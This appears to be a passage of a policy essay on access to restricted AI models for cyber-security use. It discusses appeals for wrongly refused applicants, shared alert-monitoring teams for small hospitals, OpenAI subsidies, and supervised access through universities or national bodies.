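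Some evidence supports giving applicants reasons and a chance to appeal, since a decision may change when they can learn what the objection is and respond to it. The government reversed the June order within 18 days, after Anthropic examined Amazon's report, tested other models and built a new filter. OpenAI got its general release after its experts answered officials' questions. Both companies had enough staff to negotiate full-time, however, and a lone researcher would need a much simpler process.

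An appeals process need not take much staff time. Suppose a program gets 5,000 legitimate applications a year and wrongly refuses 4% of them. If all 200 applicants appeal and each review takes an hour, one employee could handle the appeals in about five weeks.

For government restrictions, the Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule them. The June order lasted 18 days, and a court might take longer than that, so requiring the government to disclose its reasons at the start would help customers sooner than a lawsuit would.

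### Help for small organisations

Small organisations could share the cost of monitoring. If 50 hospitals with 200 users each shared a team of five analysts, each hospital would pay about $15,000 a year, or $75 per user, the same rate as the large bank. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of users each month, the team would get about 100 false alarms a month. Checking them at half an hour each would take 50 hours, leaving the analysts plenty of time for real problems.

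The shared team would know less about each hospital than its own staff do, so it couldn't tell whether a strange request came from a poisons specialist. Patients might also object to outsiders reading their notes. Under EFS, however, alerts don't include prompts or responses. When an alert arrived, the team could suspend the account if the danger looked urgent and phone someone at the hospital to look up the conversation. Many small companies already pay outside firms to watch their ordinary security alerts, which suggests that this is practical. EFS reached its first customers only in November, so there has been little time to learn how well a shared team would handle EFS alerts.

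Subsidies are further along, but they mostly pay for the model rather than the people who monitor it. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced free licences and half-price usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments, so a private hospital wouldn't qualify. The licence normally costs $15 per user per month, so a town with 200 employees would save $36,000 a year, about a quarter of what one analyst costs. The agreement also includes more support for public-sector cyber defenders, which may help the town more than the discount.

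OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, enough to give 1,000 teams $10,000 each. But OpenAI sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws, so the credits may go mostly to teams that are already well known. OpenAI later committed $1 billion to essential services. Rather than counting how many hospitals and water utilities receive a discount, the best measure of that commitment would be how many more of them can answer an alert at night.

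People who can't pass a check alone could work through an institution that can. A university could run a secure workspace where an independent researcher used a restricted model under supervision. The university would confirm her identity, keep the logs and review the alerts, so she would no longer be monitoring her own use. It could also vouch for a refugee without a passport, if the developer accepted its word. Statistical agencies already let outside researchers study confidential records in supervised facilities. This is a useful precedent, although a leaked record causes a different kind of harm from a working exploit.

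OpenAI's present terms would prevent this, because Daybreak covers only the customer's own staff. OpenAI would have to make an exception, as it has for some security vendors. In countries where no university has the staff, a national body could do the same job. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have shown that public bodies can handle frontier models before release, but they test models, so their work provides no evidence about supervising hundreds of outside users. A university or national body would also become a gatekeeper, so rejected researchers would need a way to appeal to someone outside it.
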